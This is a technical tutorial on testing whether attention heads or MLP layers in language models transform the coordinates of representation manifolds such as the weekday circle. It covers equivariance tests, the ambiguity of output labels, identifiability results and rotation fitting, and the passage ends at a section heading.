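# How to show that an attention head or MLP transforms the coordinates of a representation manifold

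## What it means for a component to transform a manifold's coordinates

Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by examining the computations inside it, has repeatedly found that language models represent certain quantities, such as weekdays, numbers or the length of a line of text, as positions along a curve. When a model correctly answers which day comes after Monday, some part of it may be taking the Monday position and moving it one step along the curve. Researchers have made claims of this kind about several models. Such a claim is meaningful only if it specifies a fixed set of output labels.

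### Activations, attention heads and MLP layers

The models discussed here are transformers, the architecture behind ChatGPT, Claude and most other language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes lists of numbers, called activations, for each token. We can treat an activation as a point in a space that has one dimension for each number in the list, so the space has hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

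The residual stream is the running activation at each token position. In their survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write one layer of a transformer as two additions to it:

h′ = h + Attn(h), and then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h is the stream entering the layer, Attn(h) is the summed output of the layer's attention heads, and MLP(h′) is the output of its multi-layer perceptron. The equations omit layer normalisation, a rescaling step. Below, a component means one attention head or one MLP layer. Each component computes a vector from the stream and adds it to the stream. The component's output is that vector, not the stream after the addition.

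An attention head moves information between token positions. Its query and key matrices, W_Q and W_K, turn the activations at two positions into a query and a key, whose dot product determines how strongly one position attends to the other. Its value and output matrices, W_V and W_O, determine what the head writes to the attending position. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes the query-key part as determining where information comes from, and the output-value part as retrieving that information and writing it back. For fixed attention weights, the head's output is linear in the activations it attends to. A head that attends entirely to one position with activation x writes W_O W_V x.

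An MLP layer works on each position separately, computing W₂σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, where σ is a nonlinear function, such as one that sets negative numbers to zero. The nonlinearity allows the layer to make some changes of coordinates that no single matrix can make.

### From activations to coordinates

A representation manifold is a curve or surface in activation space on which the values of one concept lie in order. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) defines it through a continuous one-to-one map from the concept's values to directions in activation space. Such a map turns a span of years into an unbroken curve and a wheel of hues into a closed loop, but the curve need not be straight and the loop need not lie in a plane. In the paper's three-dimensional plot of weekday activations from the model Mistral 7B, the loop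 bends through the third dimension.

Weekdays are the standard example, since Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found them arranged in calendar order around a circle. If the days are numbered from Monday = 0 to Sunday = 6 and spaced evenly, each day is a step of 360/7, or about 51.4 degrees. Monday is at 0 degrees, Tuesday at 51.4, Wednesday at 102.9 and Sunday at 308.6, and one more step returns to Monday. This angle is the intrinsic coordinate, a single number that gives the position along the manifold, however many dimensions the manifold spans. The character count that Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, found in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku is also one number per token, but its curve needs six dimensions to capture 95% of the variance.

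A coordinate rule is a fixed procedure for assigning a coordinate to an activation. Engels and colleagues projected each activation onto the five directions along which the activations vary most. They then fitted a linear map that sends activations for day α as close as possible to the point (cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7)), and used the angle of the result as the coordinate. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, instead averaged the activations for each day into a centroid, drew a smooth closed curve through the seven centroids, and gave day d the position d/7 of the way round.

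These rules can disagree. The d/7 rule spaces neighbouring days equally by definition, but Gupta and colleagues measured gaps between neighbouring centroids ranging from 44.33 to 59.81 degrees. A component that moves each centroid exactly onto the next therefore shifts the coordinate by a constant amount under the d/7 rule, but by varying amounts if the coordinate is the measured angle.

The choice of centre matters even more, so any rule that measures angles has to specify it. In ordinary web text, Gupta and colleagues found that activations for the same weekday scattered with a typical radius of 0.65 times the radius of the ring. Most of the scatter came from the preceding words, which push all seven days in a common direction. A push of that size can change the measured angle by about 40 degrees, most of the spacing between adjacent days, even though the day is the same. Subtracting each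 context's average over the seven days reduced the scatter to 0.23 times the ring's radius.

Turning around the circle by one day and then by two is the same as turning by three, and turning back by one day undoes a turn by one. Mathematicians call a set of transformations that can be composed and undone in this way a group, and they call its operation on the points of a space a group action. The seven whole-day turns form a group that works like addition modulo 7. If Monday is 0, four days after Saturday is 5 + 4 = 9, which leaves a remainder of 2, or Wednesday.

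### The claim as an equation

Let f be a component and x an activation that it reads. Let θ be the coordinate rule for the input and ψ the coordinate rule for the output. The claim that f transforms the coordinates by a map T is then

ψ(f(x)) = T(θ(x)) for activations x on the manifold.

A component f transforms a manifold's coordinates by a map T if the coordinate of its output f(x) equals T applied to the coordinate of its input x. For an attention head, x is the activation at the attended token, and f(x) is what the head writes at the attending token.

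T takes only the coordinate as input, so no single T would fit if the output day also depended on the rest of the sentence. In real networks the equation holds only approximately, so researchers have to report the error, preferably on activations not used to fit θ and ψ.

Five forms of T come up repeatedly.

| Form | T | What Wednesday (day 2) becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Copy | θ | Wednesday |
| Shift | θ + c | Thursday, with c one day |
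| Reflection | c − θ | Saturday, with c = 0 |
| Multiplication | mθ | Friday, with m = 2 |
| Sum | θ₁ + θ₂ | Saturday, with a second input of three days |

A reflection appears whenever one quantity decreases by the same amount as another increases. For example, in a line limited to 50 characters, the number of characters remaining is 50 minus the number already written, and Claude 3.5 Haiku represents both.

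Multiplying an angle on one circle can give the angle on a circle with a different period. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studies how Llama-3.1-8B represents numbers by their angles at several periods. A number n has the angle 360n/10 degrees at period 10 and 360n/5 degrees at period 5, so moving from the first circle to the second doubles the angle. For n = 14, the angles are 144 and 288 degrees after removing full turns. Doubling is not always reversible. On a full circle, 10 and 190 degrees both go to 20, and among the twelve months, January and July go to the same point. The seven days of the week stay distinct because 7 is odd, so doubling only reorders them.

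Completing a prompt such as "Two days from Monday is" requires the sum, where θ stands for a pair of coordinates. The sum is harder to compute than a shift. A single matrix can rotate a circle by a fixed angle or reflect it. But cos(θ₁ + θ₂) equals cos θ₁ cos θ₂ − sin θ₁ sin θ₂, which multiplies features of one input by features of the other, and a matrix can only compute weighted sums of features. Doubling an angle also requires products of features, unless the manifold already bends into dimensions that encode the doubled angle. Modell and colleagues suggest that one reason manifolds bend is that a linear map can read off more functions of a curve's coordinate when the curve passes through more dimensions.

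### Turning the space without moving a day

A component can rotate activations by a large angle without changing the manifold's coordinate. For example, if the residual stream had only four dimensions and the weekday circle lay in the first two, a point on the circle would be x = (cos θ, sin θ, 0, 0). A head whose output-value matrix moves the first two entries into the last two places would write (0, 0, cos θ, sin θ). Every output would be at right angles to its input, but if we measured angles in the new plane from its first axis, Monday would still be at 0 degrees and Tuesday at 51.4, so the head would only have copied the coordinate.

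Another hypothetical head, the turner, keeps the circle in its original plane and turns it by 51.4 degrees. For Monday it writes (0.623, 0.782, 0, 0), the point where Tuesday's input lies. The cosine similarity between input and output is 0.62, compared with zero for the carrier. By this measure the turner changes its input less than the carrier does, even though only the turner moves each day to a different position on the circle.

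Large rotations like the carrier's are unsurprising. As the blog Made of Bugs explains, the residual stream has no privileged basis, so its individual dimensions need not mean anything and a component can use any directions. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (Maiorca, 2026) separates a manifold's intrinsic properties, such as distances along its surface, from extrinsic ones, such as the orientation of its axes. Rotating a sphere, for example, preserves its intrinsic properties.

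Intrinsic shape also can't show whether a component transforms the coordinates, because a component that copies the days and one that rotates them both preserve every distance between days. Two scores in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) illustrate this problem. One measures how much an attention head's query matrix rearranges the distances between the average activations for each value. The other is the absolute rank correlation between the true order of the values and their order along the projection's main axis. A high rank correlation is good evidence that the order survived. But a copy, a shift and a reflection along a line would all score the same, because ranks don't change when every value moves up by one, and the absolute value hides a reversal.

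### Fixing the output labels

The turner shifts by one day only if Tuesday is at 51.4 degrees in the output plane. If a researcher puts Monday there instead and moves every other label by the same angle, the turner no longer shifts by one day.

| Input | Angle of the output | Day read, with Tuesday at 51.4° | Day read, with Monday at 51.4° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 51.4° | Tuesday | Monday |
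| Wednesday | 154.3° | Thursday | Wednesday |
| Sunday | 0° | Monday | Sunday |

With the same weights and outputs, the head is now a copier. One might object that the input labels already occupy the plane in this toy case. That objection doesn't apply to a component that writes into a fresh plane, because nothing there marks where Monday should be.

Whenever the claimed map T is reversible, replacing the output rule ψ with T⁻¹(ψ) turns the map into a copy. There are 5,040 ways to assign the seven day names to seven distinct output points. Requiring neighbouring days to stay neighbours leaves 14, but these are the seven shifts (including the copy) and seven reflections we wanted to tell apart.

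Fitting the output rule to data cannot by itself show whether a component copies the day or shifts it. If we fit a linear rule of the kind Engels and colleagues used to a component's outputs, with the input day as the target, the component appears to copy the day. If we use the following day as the target instead, the same component appears to shift the day by one. Both fits have exactly the same error because the second rule is the first one rotated by 51.4 degrees.

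Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved a much broader result of this type in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. If the maps that translate a network's activations into an algorithm's variables can be arbitrarily complex, then under mild assumptions any network matches any algorithm. They also found such maps for language models with random weights, and the maps reached a perfect score on a task of choosing the right name to complete a sentence. Requiring the maps to be linear blocks their construction, but it does not help here because rotating a circle by 51.4 degrees is itself linear.

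So the output labels have to come from somewhere other than the claim under test. There are three usual sources.

The vocabulary is the most direct choice of coordinates. A transformer begins with an embedding matrix, W_E, which turns tokens into activations, and ends with an unembedding matrix, W_U, which turns the final residual stream into a score for every token. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) writes a head's whole path from token to score as W_U W_O W_V W_E. The entry in the row for "Tuesday" and the column for "Monday" is the amount by which attending to Monday raises the score of Tuesday. The vocabulary fixes these labels, so researchers don't have to choose them. This works best for a head whose output reaches the end of the network mostly unaltered, because later layers may use an early head's output for something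 quite different.

Known task values can also supply the coordinates. Engels and colleagues combined seven days with seven durations into 49 questions, so each correct answer arises from seven different combinations. A single output rule has to work for all seven, which relabelling the input day alone cannot achieve. Only an overall offset remains free, and the known answers determine it.

The last source of labels is a later component that reads the output. If a head compares two manifolds, as the line-breaking heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku compare a character count with a line width, the matching pairs of values provide the labels.

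A weaker kind of claim needs no labels. If two heads write into the same plane and one head's angle is always 51.4 degrees ahead of the other's, rotating the labels does not change that difference.

### Two kinds of activation pairs

Much of the evidence consists of maps fitted between pairs of activations, and the pairs come in two sorts that are easy to confuse.

An edited-prompt pair holds two activations from the same layer, one for an original text and one for a changed text. Gupta and colleagues made such pairs from web excerpts that end in a weekday by replacing that final word with each of the other six days. After subtracting each context's average activation, one can find a rotation of roughly 51.4 degrees that carries each day to the next. This rotation describes how the days are laid out, but the researcher produced the shift by editing the text, so the network need not contain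 anything that performs it. GPT-2 arranges the weekdays in a circle, yet Engels and colleagues found that it answered only 8 of their 49 weekday questions correctly, where guessing would get about 7.

The equation describes input-output pairs that hold what one component read and what it wrote on a single prompt. Comparing the residual stream before and after the component can be misleading, because the later stream still contains the earlier one. Suppose the stream carries Monday at 0 degrees with a radius of 10, and a head adds Tuesday at 51.4 degrees with a radius of 2 in the same plane. The angle of the stream moves only to 7.9 degrees. If the head wrote nothing, the two streams would be identical, which could be mistaken for a faithful copy by the head.

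Edited prompts are still useful because they vary the coordinate while holding the rest of the text constant. They provide evidence about a component once one records its input and output for both versions of the prompt.

### Four claims of rising strength

The weakest claim is that the geometry exists, meaning that the activations for the seven days form an ordered ring at the component's input, and also at its output if the claim covers both. An ordered ring need not be a continuous circle. Gupta and colleagues concluded that the weekday ring behaves like seven separate states. If they are right, one can still test T on the seven days, but a shift by half a day may not correspond to anything in the model.

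A stronger claim is that the input and output coordinates are related by T, with the output labels fixed independently. This is the equation above, and it can hold even when the component doesn't apply T. Suppose an earlier layer has already computed that the day after Monday is Tuesday and stored the answer in a second plane of the stream. A head that only copies the second plane will write Tuesday whenever the first plane contains Monday. The coordinates obey a one-day shift on every prompt, but the earlier layer computed that shift, not the head.

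The third claim, that this component's weights produce T, rules such cases out. For an attention head, one can take only the part of the seven input centroids that lies in the weekday plane, multiply it by W_O W_V, and read the results with ψ. The query-key weights also have to make the head attend to the weekday. An MLP layer has no single equivalent matrix, so one has to trace the computation through its neurons or run the layer on constructed inputs in which only the weekday coordinate varies.

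The strongest claim is that the network's behaviour depends on the component carrying out T. Geometry alone is weak evidence for this. Feucht and colleagues report that Llama-3.1-8B has a weekday circle but answers weekday questions by base-10 addition, then converts the sum into a day. Testing for dependence requires an intervention, which means changing an activation while the network runs. Barez and colleagues define a component's necessity as the share of performance lost when one replaces its output with a reference value. If accuracy drops from 92% to 23%, necessity is 1 − 23/92, or 0.75. Sufficiency is the share that remains when one replaces everything except the component. Both scores measure the whole component, so a head could be necessary for reasons unrelated to weekdays. To test T itself, one has to replace the component's output for Monday with its output for Thursday and check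 that the answer moves by three days. A null result is hard to interpret because, as Barez and colleagues point out, networks often have redundant pathways that can produce the same behaviour.

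## Equivariance tests: shifting the input and checking the output

If a head shifts weekdays by one day, then changing its input from Monday to Wednesday should move its output from Tuesday to Thursday. An equivariance test checks changes of this kind. To test an attention head, a researcher can:

1. run the model on a prompt that contains Monday, and record what the head reads at that token and what it writes;
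2. replace Monday with a day a known distance away, such as Wednesday, and record both again;
3. measure how far the output has moved;
4. repeat this from every starting day.

The head passes if the same rule relates the earlier output to the later one for every starting day. Editing the prompt can also change where the head attends, so the researcher should check that it still attends to the weekday.

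### The error formula

A function f is equivariant if, for every transformation g in a group and every input x,

f(ρ_in(g)x) = ρ_out(g)f(x).

Here g could be "two days later". The input action ρ_in(g) moves an input activation by two days, and the output action ρ_out(g) is the matching movement of the output. The two actions need not look alike. If the output action leaves everything in place, f is invariant, which is a special case of equivariance. Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026), in *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, give a simple measure of error, the squared distance between the two sides:

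EE = ‖f(ρ_in(g)x) − ρ_out(g)f(x)‖²

The turner, the hypothetical head that rotates the weekday circle by 51.4 degrees, has an error of zero. It writes Monday at 51.4 degrees and Wednesday at 154.3 degrees. Rotating the Monday output by two days (102.9 degrees) also gives 154.3 degrees.

Gupta and colleagues found that the days are unevenly spaced in real models, so rotating an activation by exactly 51.4 degrees can miss the next day by more than 8 degrees. Swapping the word in the prompt avoids both this problem and the points between days, which may not correspond to any value.

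### What a pass implies

Suppose the output coordinate always moves by the same amount as the input coordinate:

T(θ + α) = T(θ) + α for all θ and α.

Setting θ = 0 gives T(α) = T(0) + α, so T must be a shift, T(θ) = θ + c, where c = T(0).

If the output moves m times as far as the input, the same step gives T(θ) = mθ + c. On a full circle, m must be an integer, because a full turn of the input must return the output to its starting point. A reflection has m = −1, and a component whose output doesn't depend on the day has m = 0.

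With seven days, testing steps of one day is enough, because longer steps are made up of these. The table shows how many days forward the output moves for five hypothetical components. The last component gives the next working day, so its output is Monday when the input is Friday, Saturday or Sunday.

| Change in input | Copy | Next day | Reflection | Doubling | Next working day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
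| Monday to Tuesday | 1 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| Thursday to Friday | 1 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 3 |
| Friday to Saturday | 1 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 0 |

Only the last component fails the test. The copy and next-day columns are identical because a copy is a shift with c = 0. So c has to be measured separately, by reading at least one output with independently fixed labels. If the output for Monday reads as Tuesday, c is one day. Rotating all the output labels changes c but not the test result.

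Whether c matters depends on the claim. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) proposes that any claim about a representation should specify which transformations change only how the representation is described. If rotating the output circle is one of them, copying the day and shifting it by one day count as the same operation.

Passing the test implies more for an attention head with fixed attention weights, because the head's output is then linear in its input. Let A be the two-by-two matrix that maps the input plane to the output plane. If the days are evenly spaced and A commutes with a rotation by 51.4 degrees, A must be a rotation multiplied by a scale factor. Such a matrix commutes with every rotation, so a head that passes on the seven days also passes on all the angles between them. The angle of A is c, which need not be a whole number of days.

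A component that adds two inputs a and b, such as a day and a number of days, needs a separate test for each input. If raising a by any amount α always raises the output by α, and the same holds for b, then the output is T(a, b) = a + b + c, where c is the constant T(0, 0).

Shifting both inputs together is a weaker test. Ông and Bökman (2026), in *Inherent Trade-offs when Enforcing Correct Data Symmetries in Multi-head Self-attention*, describe modular addition as having the symmetry that adding g to both inputs adds 2g to the sum. But 2a and 3a − b also increase by 2g, because they differ from a + b only by multiples of a − b, which a joint shift doesn't change. A network can therefore pass the test and still add wrongly. Ông and Bökman trained one attention layer to output the pairwise sums of three numbers modulo 15, with an extra penalty for breaking the symmetry. The penalty fell to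 about 0.0001, but the network got none of the test questions right.

### Assuming the output action

Calculating the error requires an output action, which a researcher can choose in advance. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022) did this for hundreds of image classifiers in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*. They applied tiny rotations and translations to an image, then reversed the transformation on a layer's output if that output was image-like and left the output alone otherwise. The Lie derivative is the rate at which the result changes, and it is zero for an equivariant function. Because Lie derivatives obey the chain rule, they could also calculate how much each layer contributed to a network's total error.

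An equivariance test can give a large error for a perfect component if we assume the wrong output transformation. For example, the carrier, the hypothetical head that copies the weekday circle into a new plane, makes no mistakes. But if we assume that its output rotates in the original plane, a one-day shift gives a squared error of 0.75 on outputs of length 1.

Schlesinger and colleagues found the same problem in trained networks that process sets of points. A network built to be exactly equivariant to rotations had an error of 0.9999 on a version of Gruver and colleagues' measure, the worst of four networks. An untrained network had the lowest error, 0.2518. Its output hardly changed when its input did, so there was little change to count as error.

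### Fitting the output action

Another option is to fit the output action to pairs of outputs recorded before and after the shift, as Lenc and Vedaldi did for image networks in 2015. *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a recent version that learns one matrix for each generator of the group. A generator is a transformation that produces others when repeated. For weekdays, "one day later" generates all seven shifts. The fitted matrix M should therefore work from every starting day, M³ should move outputs by three days, and M⁷ should leave them unchanged. Fitting a separate matrix for each starting day would not test equivariance.

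Because M is fitted to edited-prompt pairs, it rotates the outputs by 51.4 degrees whether the component copies the day or shifts it by one day. Finding that rotation is therefore not evidence that the component shifts anything.

### Leaving the output action unspecified

Schlesinger and colleagues wanted to test equivariance without assuming or fitting an output action. They started from the fact that group actions can be undone, so if f is equivariant, the output before the shift determines the output after it, and vice versa.

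Normalised mutual information (NMI) measures how far two variables determine each other. The entropy H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y in bits, and the mutual information I(Y; Y′) is how much of that uncertainty disappears once Y′ is known. Then

NMI = 2I(Y; Y′) / (H(Y) + H(Y′)).

NMI is 0 if the variables are independent and 1 if each determines the other. If all seven days are equally common, the component that gives the next working day scores about 0.82 for a one-day shift. It scores below 1 because an output of Monday could have come from Friday, Saturday or Sunday, so the output after the shift could be either Monday or Tuesday.

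Schlesinger and colleagues proved that exact equivariance requires an NMI of 1. A lower score therefore rules out exact equivariance, but a score of 1 does not show that the component follows any particular rule. Any component that gives a different output for every input will score 1. For example, a head that wrote the seven days in a scrambled order would score 1, because each output would still identify the input day and therefore the output for the following day.

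The NMI score was tested on two standard image filters, using all 65,536 black-and-white images of four by four pixels. The Laplacian compares each pixel with its surroundings and treats all four sides alike, so it is equivariant to quarter turns. Sobel-X responds to left-to-right changes in brightness, which a quarter turn makes vertical. After a 90-degree rotation, NMI was 1.000 for the Laplacian and 0.195 for Sobel-X. After 180 degrees, it was 1.000 for both. A half turn reverses the sign of the Sobel-X output, but NMI stays at 1.000 because that change is reversible. A test that assumed the output turns with the image would have reported a large error.

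NMI works badly when there are many possible outputs. If every output is unique, any pairing of outputs is one-to-one, so even randomly shuffled pairs score 1. The score on shuffled pairs is called the null. Schlesinger and colleagues kept the null low by reducing each filtered image to four coarse numbers. With the full 16-bit outputs, the Laplacian had 45,707 different outputs and its null rose from about 0.8 bits to 14.4 bits. Raw activations in a language model would cause the same problem because they almost never repeat exactly.

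For activations they used centred kernel alignment (CKA). This method builds a table of the similarities, usually dot products, between the outputs for a set of inputs, and a second table for the shifted inputs. It then centres both tables and measures how closely they match, from 0 to 1. Rotating or reflecting all the outputs leaves their dot products unchanged, so exact equivariance gives a CKA of 1 if the output action is a rotation or reflection. As with NMI, the converse does not hold. On an evenly spaced weekday ring, copying, shifting, reflecting and doubling all give a CKA of 1, so the score can't be used to determine m or c.

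### An equivariant output that no matrix can describe

An output action need not be linear. Suppose a head writes (cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ). This output determines the day, so it also determines the output after a one-day shift. But after a shift by α, the last number becomes cos 2θ cos 2α − sin 2θ sin 2α, and the head did not write sin 2θ. Computing sin 2θ from the first two numbers requires multiplying them, which is not a linear operation.

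Schlesinger and colleagues created this situation with what they call an energy readout, which replaces a filter's output with some weighted sums of its values, followed by the squares of other weighted sums. The replacement loses no information, so the Laplacian remains exactly equivariant.

| Score | Perfect value | Plain output | Energy readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error if the output is assumed not to change | 0 | 1.49 | 1.36 |
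| Error left by a fitted map | 0 | 0 | about 0.7 |
| Linear CKA | 1 | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| NMI | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The fitted maps were informative when compared with a control, although an error of 0.7 would look like a clear failure on its own. They left 1.5 to 2 times as much error for Sobel-X as for the Laplacian. CKA separated the two filters much better, with 0.738 for the Laplacian and 0.007 for Sobel-X. But 0.738 is well below 1, so CKA also failed to show that the equivariance was exact. The assumed action was uninformative because it gave nearly the same error for both filters and for shuffled pairs.

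CKA can also miss errors. In another experiment, Schlesinger and colleagues discarded some of the pixels in a network's feature map, which raised the true equivariance error from 0.134 to 0.217. CKA stayed above 0.999, because the damage to each feature map was small and hardly changed the similarities between them. Shuffled pairs scored only about 0.07, so CKA could distinguish matched pairs from mismatched ones, but it was not sensitive enough to show the damage.

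These scores also don't identify which component is responsible. Schlesinger and colleagues transformed the network's input and then read a layer, so a high score reflects everything the network did up to that layer. A researcher testing one head also has to know how that head's input moved.

### From the whole network to its layers

If a model can name the day after any given day, the network as a whole passes an equivariance test on the seven days. Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant*, proved that under certain conditions each layer of an equivariant network must also be equivariant, for some group action on each hidden layer.

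The main condition is identifiability. Different weights can compute the same function. For instance, swapping two neurons along with their incoming and outgoing weights doesn't change the function. Weights are identifiable if all other weights that compute the same function differ from them only by hidden symmetries like this one, which transform one layer's output and undo the change at the next layer's input. The network can have unused or duplicate neurons if the smaller network without them is identifiable. The first layer's weights must also be able to absorb any transformation of the network's input, and the last layer's weights any transformation of its output.

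The proof takes an equivariant network and a transformation g, such as a one-day shift, and builds g into the first layer's weights and the inverse of g into the last layer's. Because the network is equivariant, these changes cancel and it still computes the same function. By identifiability, the old and new weights differ only by one hidden symmetry per layer, and this symmetry is how the layer responds to g. The symmetries are unique, so the symmetry for two successive shifts must be the product of the symmetries for each shift, which means they form a group action.

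How widely the theorem applies depends on which networks are identifiable.

| Network | Is it identifiable? | Hidden symmetries |
|---|---|---|
| MLP with tanh | Proved | Reordering neurons and flipping signs |
| MLP with certain sigmoidal functions | Proved | Reordering neurons |
| MLP with sufficiently high powers | Proved | Reordering and rescaling neurons |
| Linear network with equal hidden widths | Proved | Any invertible matrix |
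| Single-head attention without softmax | Proved | Any invertible matrix |
| Deep MLP with ReLU | Partly open | At least reordering and positive rescaling |
| Deep softmax attention | Partly open | For each head, any invertible matrix; reordering heads |

Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, studied networks that use ReLU, the function that sets negative numbers to zero. They proved that if the input and hidden layers are at least two neurons wide, at least one region of the possible weights is identifiable. They also found regions where the weights are not identifiable even though no neuron can be removed. Whether a trained ReLU network's weights are identifiable therefore depends on where they lie.

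Konda (2026) proved in *Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention* that the function computed by a deep single-head softmax attention network almost always determines each layer's attention scores, but only the product of the layers' value matrices. One layer could rotate the weekday circle by 51.4 degrees, or two layers could split the rotation, and the network would compute the same function as long as the later weights were adjusted to match. So you can't tell from the network's behaviour alone which layer performs the shift.

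Konda's networks have no MLP layers, no skip connections and no mask to stop tokens from attending to later ones. Shahverdi and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover skip connections either, but every transformer discussed here has them, because they create the residual stream. The theorem also assumes equivariance for every possible input vector, which correct answers about the seven days of the week do not guarantee.

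Even where the theorem applies, the weights it describes may not be the network's actual weights. Shahverdi and colleagues give an example with two hidden neurons. One computes σ(x₁ + x₂), and the other computes σ(2x₁ + 3x₂) but has an outgoing weight of zero. Swapping x₁ and x₂ never changes the network's output, but it changes the second neuron's activation in a way that no reordering of the neurons can match. Setting that neuron's incoming weights to zero makes the layer equivariant without affecting the output.

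### A hidden action without a visible circle

The theorem guarantees that the hidden action comes from the layer's own symmetries, but it doesn't determine the action's form. In an MLP, these symmetries often just reorder the neurons. For example, a layer could have seven neurons, each active for one day, and a one-day shift would move the activity to the next neuron. All seven activation vectors would be equally far apart, so Monday would be no closer to Tuesday than to Friday.

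We could still find a plane in which the days appear in calendar order and the shift rotates them by 51.4 degrees. But in another plane, the days would form an equally large ring in the order Monday, Friday, Tuesday, Saturday, Wednesday, Sunday, Thursday, and the shift would rotate them by 102.9 degrees.

A ReLU layer can also shift a circle without any matching action on its neurons. *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries* (Bökman and Kahl, 2023) uses a lemma that a linear transformation can be moved from before a ReLU to after it only if it reorders the neurons and multiplies them by positive numbers. A one-day shift, which rotates the plane by 51.4 degrees, does neither. But suppose an MLP layer has four neurons that compute the positive parts of cos θ, sin θ, −cos θ and −sin θ. Subtracting the third from the first gives cos θ, and subtracting the fourth from the second gives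 sin θ, so the outgoing weights can recover both and rotate the result by any angle. The layer then shifts every point on the circle correctly, although no reordering or rescaling of its four neurons corresponds to a one-day shift.

Shahverdi and colleagues saw signs of this trick in small image networks trained to respond consistently to mirrored images. They fitted a matrix to predict a layer's activations for a mirrored image from those for the original. In networks trained to reproduce their input, the relative error after the first nonlinearity was 0.029 with tanh but 0.40 with GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. After the next weight matrix, the GELU error fell to 0.11. Testing only the hidden neurons would have underestimated the GELU network's equivariance, so it is safer to test an MLP layer's output.

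Ông and Bökman proved that an attention layer can be equivariant even when its individual heads are not. Transforming one head's weights may produce the weights of another head, so that the heads trade places and their total output is still correct. A head that fails a test on whole-day shifts could therefore still belong to an equivariant layer, although a group of seven day shifts only lets heads trade places in cycles of seven. If the layer is equivariant to all rotations of a circle, heads cannot trade places, and each head must pass the test by itself or together with any heads that share its query-key matrix.

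The heads in Ông and Bökman's modular addition networks formed such cycles, but only with the extra penalty for breaking the symmetry. When they trained a network on the addition task alone, it learned to add without becoming equivariant. Its inputs were one-hot vectors, which have a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, and the task placed no constraint on how the network treated any other input. A component could likewise shift all seven weekdays correctly and still fail when a researcher rotates its input to a point that the model never produces.

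## Fitting a rotation or other map to pairs of activations

Researchers can fit a map to a component's activations without guessing in advance how it transforms the weekday circle. They record the component's inputs and outputs on many prompts, then compute the rotation, or some more flexible map, that comes closest to turning the inputs into the outputs. The computation is easy and often gives an excellent fit, but an excellent fit can be unavoidable when there are only seven days to match.

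### From prompts to a fitted map

Suppose we suspect that a head shifts weekdays by one day. For each prompt, we record the activation x that the head reads at the weekday token and the vector y that it writes. If the model normalises the residual stream before the head reads it, x should be the normalised version.

A full matrix between two 4,096-dimensional spaces has almost 17 million entries, too many to determine from a few hundred prompts. Researchers therefore reduce the dimension first, usually by keeping the few directions along which activations vary most. Inputs and outputs need separate reductions because the head may write into a different plane from the one it reads. Averaging over contexts, or subtracting each context's average, removes variation unrelated to the day.

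We then fit a map on some of the days and use it to predict the outputs for the others. We compare the prediction error with a null, such as the error after shuffling the pairs. A common score is R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always predicting the average output.

### Rotations, affine maps and generators

Let the columns of X be the inputs and the columns of Y the matching outputs, each with its average subtracted. An orthogonal matrix R preserves all lengths and angles, so it is either a rotation or a rotation combined with a reflection. Finding the R that minimises ‖RX − Y‖² is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, which Peter Schönemann solved in 1964. Expanding the square gives

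‖RX − Y‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 tr(RXYᵀ),

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Only the last term depends on R. The singular value decomposition writes YXᵀ as UΣVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and Σ is diagonal with no negative entries. The trace then becomes tr(UᵀRVΣ). Because UᵀRV is orthogonal, none of its entries can exceed 1, so the trace is largest when UᵀRV is the identity matrix. The solution is therefore

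R = UVᵀ.

For the turner, YXᵀ is 3.5 times a rotation by 51.4 degrees, and R is that rotation. For the carrier, R turns every vector by 90 degrees, so the angle between x and Rx does not equal the shift. To find the shift, we have to apply R to Monday and identify the resulting point using independently fixed output labels.

If R includes a reflection and we want a pure rotation, we can reverse the sign of the column of U for the smallest singular value. In a plane, this prevents the fit from reversing the order of the days. In three or more dimensions, a rotation can still reverse the order by turning the ring over.

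An affine fit, y ≈ Ax + b, can also stretch, shear and flatten. With centred data, least squares gives A = YXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹ if the inverse exists, and b is then set so that the mean of Ax + b equals the mean of y. The extra freedom is useful when the input ring is round and the output ring is an ellipse, but it also makes fitting noise easier.

A generator fit produces a whole family of maps. It looks for one matrix G such that

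exp(αG) = I + αG + α²G²/2 + α³G³/6 + …

moves activations by α, for every shift α in the data. If Gᵀ = −G, every member of the family is a rotation. In a plane, G has rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), and exp(αG) is the rotation by α radians. Two shifts always combine correctly, because exp(αG) exp(βG) = exp((α + β)G). For a full turn to return every point to its start, each plane that G rotates has to turn a whole number of times.

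Whole-day shifts can't determine the generator G. A plane that turns eight times a week rotates 411.4 degrees per day, which is a full turn plus 51.4 degrees, so on whole days it matches a plane that turns once a week. The two differ at half a day, when the faster plane has rotated 205.7 degrees and the slower one 25.7 degrees. Choosing between their generators requires activations that lie between days, and these may not exist. Gupta and colleagues tried to produce some by adding 22 clock times to sentences about a weekday. The times moved the activations by at most 6.3 degrees around the ring, and phrases such as "very rainy" moved them about as far. Researchers have also fitted helices to numbers, which offer many more values than weekdays.

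### When a perfect fit means nothing

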